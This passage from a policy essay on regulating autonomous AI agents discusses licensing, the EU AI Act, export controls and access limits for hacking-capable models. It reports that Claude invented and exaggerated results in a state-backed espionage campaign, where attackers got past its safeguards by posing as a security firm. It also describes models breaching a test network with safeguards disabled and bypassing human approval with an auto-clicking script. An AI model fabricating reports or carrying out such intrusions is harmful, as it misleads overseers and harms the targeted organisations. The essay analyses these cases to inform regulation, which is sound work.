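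A certificate like this would be useful to a deployer who wants an agent that asks before it acts. But it doesn't establish that the agent is safe at its level of autonomy, because an agent can consult its user constantly and still give her bad information. The certificate also applies only to a particular model, set of tools and environment. If a developer adds a tool that can change a database, the certificate lapses and the developer has to renew it, perhaps by a faster procedure if the change is small. Private issuers would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be judging the customers who pay them.

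The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are broader, covering AI in certain regulated products and in listed areas such as hiring, education and the courts. The provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether the system complies. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself, so it usually doesn't need official permission.

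A system in a listed area is exempt from these duties if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, or prepares material for a person's assessment. In effect, this exempts systems with little autonomy. An agent that puts job applications in date order could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not, because systems that profile people are always high-risk. The provider first decides whether its own system qualifies, so it has an incentive to decide that it does.

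Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that an AI agent isn't necessarily high-risk under the Act. They note that legislators have postponed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Their larger criticism is that the Act suits systems with clear boundaries and stable risks.

They illustrate this with a vending machine that Anthropic had its Claude model run. At first the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked. An improved version, with a second agent as its chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An inspector who tested it at Anthropic might have approved it. The models are now old and the losses were trivial, but such a difference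 in results between two offices would be a problem for any license based on a single test.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to decide which steps need a person's approval. It also recommends testing agents, restricting them to approved services, and training the people who use them. Companies can follow this advice whatever an agent's purpose, but they face no penalty for ignoring it, and that includes the careless companies a license is meant to stop.

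The United States has a voluntary arrangement too. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, to carry out an accord they signed at the White House on September 29. The minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, so the auditors will start without a common standard. The accord also covers only six large developers, but whoever deploys an agent decides whether it can spend money without asking. Outside audits could still become the core of a licensing system if Congress made them compulsory and let an official act on bad results.

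### The case against licensing

Critics worry that licenses protect the companies that already have them. Suppose an application costs $5 million in testing and paperwork. That is $1,000 per vehicle for a company with 5,000 vehicles, but $100,000 per vehicle for a start-up with 50. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Skeptics replied that his own company would benefit. Small drone operators similarly complained that the FAA had designed Part 108 for large, well-funded companies.

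Delay can also lead to deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars could take over a tenth of all driving and halve the death rate there, each year of delay would mean about 2,000 more deaths. These deaths are harder to see than deaths in a driverless crash, and an official is far less likely to lose her job over them. That is a reason to require at first that driverless cars be somewhat safer than human drivers, and then raise the standard as the systems improve.

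A more technical objection is that software may change too often to be tested. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would need more than two and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If its software changes weekly, no version finishes the test. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes the same difficulty with robots that keep learning after they are sold, but still recommends mandatory testing and certification. Regulators can't reasonably examine every update, but they can require a new test when a change is material, as the trading rules do. American medical regulators already let manufacturers of some AI devices get a plan of future changes approved, and changes within the plan need no new application. A driving company could similarly agree in advance to run each version through a fixed set of simulated crashes and to return to the previous version if the results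 got worse.

The hardest objection to licensing is that general-purpose agents have no fixed setting. California can license a car to drive in San Francisco on clear days, but no test could cover everything an agent might do, and a license limited to the tested tasks would be obsolete within months.

The trading rules suggest a way around this, because they put the duty on the firm that uses an algorithm and don't require a license for the algorithm itself. Similar rules could let a business's agents make large payments or delete other people's data without approval if the business notified a regulator, kept to a spending limit, tested each material change, and could stop all its agents at once. The business would have to prove only that its agents can't exceed those limits, not that they are safe at everything. A one-person shop could meet these duties with settings its supplier provides,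 so the barrier to entry would be low.

Operators should need a license before using an agent that could kill people with a single mistake, such as a security robot allowed to use force or a system that controls a chemical plant. Notification and limits aren't enough in these cases, and the license can be specific because the agent does a known task in a known place. For other agents, officials don't yet have a test good enough to justify requiring a full license. Failure reports from businesses that notify officials, like the hard-braking and breakdown data California collects from driverless fleets, would help officials develop one.

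## Deciding who may have access

Licenses and lawsuits do little to stop a swindler who ignores the law or a spy whom no court can reach. An access rule instead makes the seller responsible for checking buyers, and authorities can find and penalize a seller who fails to do so. Such a rule does little to prevent accidents, because careless people pass identity checks as easily as careful ones.

Autonomy increases the number of people who could misuse a tool. Lockpicks are useless to someone who can't pick locks, so the public has some protection even if any shop sells them. In a hypothetical city of a million people, one in 1,000 would break into a company's network if they could, and one in 100 knows how. If the two traits are independent, ten people are both willing and able to do it. A system that does the whole break-in raises that number to 1,000. The real increase is probably smaller,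 since people who want to break into networks are more likely to have learned how.

A chatbot can supply skill too, so part of this increase comes from capability. But a chatbot's user still has to carry out the advice, notice when a step has failed and describe the failure well enough to get help. An agent takes over those jobs and also supplies the labor that multiplied the swindler's victims.

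### What the export lists cover

A company needs a license to export an item on an export control list, unless an exemption applies. Several entries on these lists cover machines that work far from people, and some of these entries seem at first to be about autonomy.

The clearest wording on autonomy concerns underwater vehicles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods, has for years listed unmanned submersibles designed to set a course "without real-time human assistance". But the same entry has also covered submersibles that a person steers through an acoustic link, which, like the autonomous ones, don't need a cable back to the ship.

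The American entry for civilian drones, which the Federal Register reprinted in January 2026, covers drones designed for controlled flight outside the operator's "natural vision" (unaided eyesight) if they can stay up for at least an hour. It covers those that can stay up for between 30 minutes and an hour only if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 25 knots. A technical note defines the operator as a person who "initiates or commands" the flight. Someone who presses a launch button and walks away therefore counts as an operator, as does a pilot in goggles, and the entry treats their drones alike. It doesn't cover a drone that navigates by itself but can fly for only 20 minutes.

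Crop sprayers are on the lists because of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an agreement among governments that originally covered missiles able to carry nuclear warheads. In 1993 its members extended it to ways of delivering chemical and biological weapons. The American entry, published in the Federal Register (2004), covers spraying drones that can carry more than 20 liters and either have "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability", such as an autopilot, or let a person fly them beyond direct vision.

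Under this entry, autonomy alone can determine whether a drone is listed. The entry doesn't apply to a 30-liter sprayer that a farmer can fly only by hand and within sight, but adding an autopilot puts the same machine on the list. Since autopilots are now common on farm drones, tank size probably decides most cases.

The MTCR's strictest category does not depend on the operator. It covers drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, and MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) excludes data-link limits from the range calculation. A drone with fuel for 400 kilometers is therefore rated at 400 kilometers even if its radio reaches only 50. This is sensible because a buyer can install a better radio or an autopilot later.

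| Entry | What puts a machine on the list | Can adding autonomy put it there? |
|---|---|---|
| Submersibles (Wassenaar) | Setting its own course, or certain wireless command links | Yes |
| Civilian drones (US) | Flight out of sight, plus endurance | Only if it makes flight out of sight possible |
| Spraying drones (US) | Capacity over 20 liters, plus an autopilot or remote flight out of sight | Yes |
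| Largest drones (MTCR) | Payload and range | No |

Other definitions track autonomy no better. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines an "unmanned" aircraft as any aircraft that can fly with nobody on board. Its definition of a robot excludes arms that a person can only steer by hand or remote control, but it also excludes machines that repeat a fixed sequence. An arm counts as a robot largely because its user can reprogram it.

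The lists cover machines based more on how far they can operate from a person than on how autonomous they are. That suits the lists' purpose, since a drone that can deliver poison from far away is dangerous whoever steers it. But a machine's place on the lists doesn't depend on whether it chooses what to do when it arrives. A legislator who wants a rule about self-targeting drones or AI agents can borrow the phrase used for underwater vehicles, but would have to drop the alternatives listed with it.

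### The American drone rule of January 2026

On January 20, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department relaxed its export controls on civilian drones. Companies can now ship drones with a maximum flight time of less than an hour to most Wassenaar countries without a license. Before that, they could do so only for Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Certain long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers can go to a narrower group of allies under an exception that requires notifications and reports, as long as the aircraft can't carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers.

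The department gave two main reasons. Foreign companies already sell similar short-endurance drones widely, and features that once gave an army an advantage now come in cheap consumer products. It also wanted to help American manufacturers, as President Trump had ordered in June 2025.

The department expects 30 fewer license applications a year. It estimates that each takes about half an hour to submit, so exporters will save about 15 hours a year on paperwork. They will surely save more by avoiding delays and legal advice. Thirty is still a small number, either because few companies export such drones or because the old requirement discouraged them from trying.

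The relief applied equally to piloted and self-navigating drones with the same endurance. A stricter rule for self-navigating drones would have achieved little, because autopilots are as easy to buy abroad as the drones are. An access rule protects people only if the buyer can't get the same thing elsewhere, and for AI models it is often uncertain whether they can.

### A spying campaign run mostly by a model

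Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the company's full account of a spying campaign in which hackers had Claude do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in its summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, that there were about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

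Anthropic acknowledged that Claude exaggerated some results and invented others, so the hackers had to check its output. If Claude had worked as well as the people it replaced, its share of the work would have let the hackers attack five to ten times as many targets.

Several security researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers. Others thought the tools were too ordinary to justify the alarm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected a campaign to get open models regulated out of existence. The 80 to 90 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because people chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, and those few decisions may matter more than hundreds of routine actions.

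Later evidence supports the general pattern. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine software written for testing defenses with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that the agents' tools "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker. The attackers gain speed, persistence and low cost.

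This is close to a real-world version of the fixed-capability test, and it suggests that autonomy adds to the harm even when capability hardly changes. The NCSC also found that these attacks are noisy and therefore easy for defenders to detect, at least until somebody writes quieter software.

### A hardened network for $168

The AI Security Institute (AISI), whose July hacking test reached outsiders, has also tested whether models could break into a much better defended network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

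*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $100 an hour, $168 would pay for less than two hours of a human expert's work.

The conditions helped the models in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists them:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
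- The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left less to navigate, but also fewer ways in.

The models also had no internet access. AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what these models can do, but the results don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could stay hidden from a competent security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test on real software and hardware, reported less dramatic results. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

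The change since the spring is still large. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AI Security Institute network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the institute.

### Four ways to limit access

The developers of these models already restrict who can use them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. This is the simplest measure, but it excludes nearly everyone, including most people who have to defend a network.

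OpenAI restricts access by vetting users. In August, it divided its Daybreak program for security professionals into two tiers, with a more advanced model for the upper one (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In November, it added a model trained to find and confirm weaknesses while staying within limits that the researcher sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This training matters because even an honest, vetted user can lose control of an agent.

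OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on risky requests, and reserves a version that refuses less often for a small group of approved users, whom it continues to monitor. Everyone else gets the more restricted version, which a hobbyist can use for most things without proving who he is.

These measures depend on a fourth, keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) on the company's own servers. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts and notified the affected organizations. Anthropic could not have done either if the hackers had been running a downloaded copy of the model.

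Identity checks have to be more accurate when the product is more autonomous. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a hacking model, and 100 of them are criminals who each carried out one attack a month before the model existed. The check stops 90 percent of the criminals and refuses 5 percent of the others, so it admits ten criminals and turns away about 5,000 honest people.

| Attacks a month | Model makes each user 10 times as productive | Model makes each user 100 times as productive |
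|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Check stops 90 percent of criminals | 190 | 1,090 |
| Nobody gets the model | 100 | 100 |

The check works equally well in both columns, but in the second it leaves almost 11 times as many attacks as there were before the model. The figures exaggerate the difference because they assume that targets never run out. They also leave out resale, in which a criminal who fails the check buys access from someone who passed it. The NCSC says attackers are doing this. The company therefore has to keep monitoring buyers after the check so that it notices, for example, when a two-person security firm starts running 500 agents.

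The hackers in the Claude campaign claimed to work for a security firm testing defenses. A model can't verify such a story from the conversation. Proof of the firm's identity and the client's permission would have been much harder to fake, though a government's spies can create a front company.

### Defenders without tools and companies as gatekeepers

Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find weaknesses in software. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, credits AI with helping people find and fix weaknesses faster than ever. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand in one month. An access rule that stops such people from using a model could do more harm than good.

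Companies choose who counts as a defender, and they don't always choose well. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the National Security Agency had access to Mythos Preview while CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American government networks and infrastructure, did not. Commercial interests also influence these choices. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes six months of subsidized access for organizations that could not otherwise afford it. The subsidy is generous and answers part of the objection, but it also gives OpenAI many customers who may find it hard to leave.

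Britain's rules on poisons divide the work better: the Home Office vets the buyer, and the shopkeeper only checks the license. A government could likewise vet security professionals once, give reasons for a refusal, allow appeals, and require every developer to accept the result. It would need staff who can tell a real security firm from a front, and it might favor its own contractors. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* suggests a complementary approach, in which companies release some defensive tools as open source and Congress funds nonprofits that find and repair weaknesses. That would reach volunteers who will never apply for access.

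Limits on autonomy might hinder defenders less than limits on skill. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital can't let an agent restart its servers without approval, whereas a criminal doesn't care what breaks. If a defender already has a person review the agent's changes, a rule requiring that review adds little burden. The rule would be more restrictive for companies that use unattended agents to search their own systems for weaknesses, so they should be able to get permission to do that.

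### How long a restriction lasts

One company's restriction on access works only until somebody else offers a similar product. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model performed about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. AISI also thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, so a developer can produce a dangerous model without intending to.

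Access restrictions fail altogether for open-weight models, since users can strip out the safeguards. The AI Security Institute found in its 2025 evaluations that these models were six to ten months behind the best ones, and it has since measured smaller gaps. It cautions that these gaps don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in hacking ability. Legislators should still plan for open models to lag by months rather than years.

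A delay can help if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. Suppose defenders with the new model fix 10 percent of the remaining weaknesses each month. After four months 66 percent would be left, and after eight months 43 percent (0.9⁸). If the access rule shuts out most defenders as well, and they fix only 3 percent a month, 78 percent would be left after eight months. Defenders would therefore gain more from a four-month head start with access than from an eight-month one in which most of them lack it. New software brings new weaknesses, so the real gains would be smaller, but the comparison should hold.

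A government could also forbid the release of the most dangerous weights. This would stop a company in its jurisdiction, but not one in a country that sees open models as a way to compete. It would also keep the weights from people with good reasons to run a model themselves, such as a hospital that won't send patients' records to an outside company. A ban is easiest to defend when a model has a severely dangerous capability that no open model has yet. It would come too late for the attacks the NCSC is seeing now. The agency says standard security practice would prevent nearly all of them, and it works whatever model the attacker has.

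### The same skill without the autonomy

Some people would base access rules on capability alone, as most of the export lists do. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" model for cybersecurity combines capability with autonomy. A model meets it if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. A model that needed an expert's guidance to do the same things might fall short. One way to judge whether that is reasonable is to ask how much harm would remain if the model kept its skill but lost its autonomy.

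Much of the harm in the spying campaign would probably have been prevented if the hackers had needed to direct and approve every step. If attacking one organization by hand takes 100 hours and Claude did 85 percent of the work, the hackers spent 15 hours on each target, or 450 hours on all 30. Directing and approving every step might have taken them 40 hours per target, so the same 450 hours would have covered 11 targets. With no AI at all, they could have attacked four or five.

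Removing autonomy would therefore have spared perhaps 19 of the 30 organizations, but not the most valuable ones, because spies with limited time would have attacked those first. A government could also have assigned more people. Anthropic reported the share of work used here, and the hours are invented, but any similar figures lead to the same conclusion, that autonomy affected how many organizations the group could attack more than whether it could attack any.

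On AISI's network, by contrast, an attacker who had to approve every step would have needed a median of about 15 hours at a computer. That would not deter someone determined to get into one particular company. Attacking 1,000 such networks would take 15,400 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work, though the attacker could shorten this by supervising several attacks at once.

Capability is therefore the better trigger for vetting users where a single successful attack would be a disaster, as with a power grid or a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses. Anyone seeking access to a model capable of such an attack should be vetted, even if the model stops for approval at every step. Autonomy is the better trigger for ordinary crime against poorly defended targets, where attackers have enough skill but lack time. A rule based only on capability would miss the attacks the NCSC describes,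 because the tools used in them give a typical attacker no new abilities.

The measures in use today mainly limit the tasks a model will help with. A developer could also limit autonomy by letting unverified users run a few agents for an hour at a time and verified users run hundreds overnight. The limits would have to apply to running time and the number of agents, since a user could get around a requirement for human approval with a short program that clicks "approve". Most hobbyists would never notice these limits. A criminal could spread his agents over many accounts, but he would need many identities, and buying them costs money and leaves traces.
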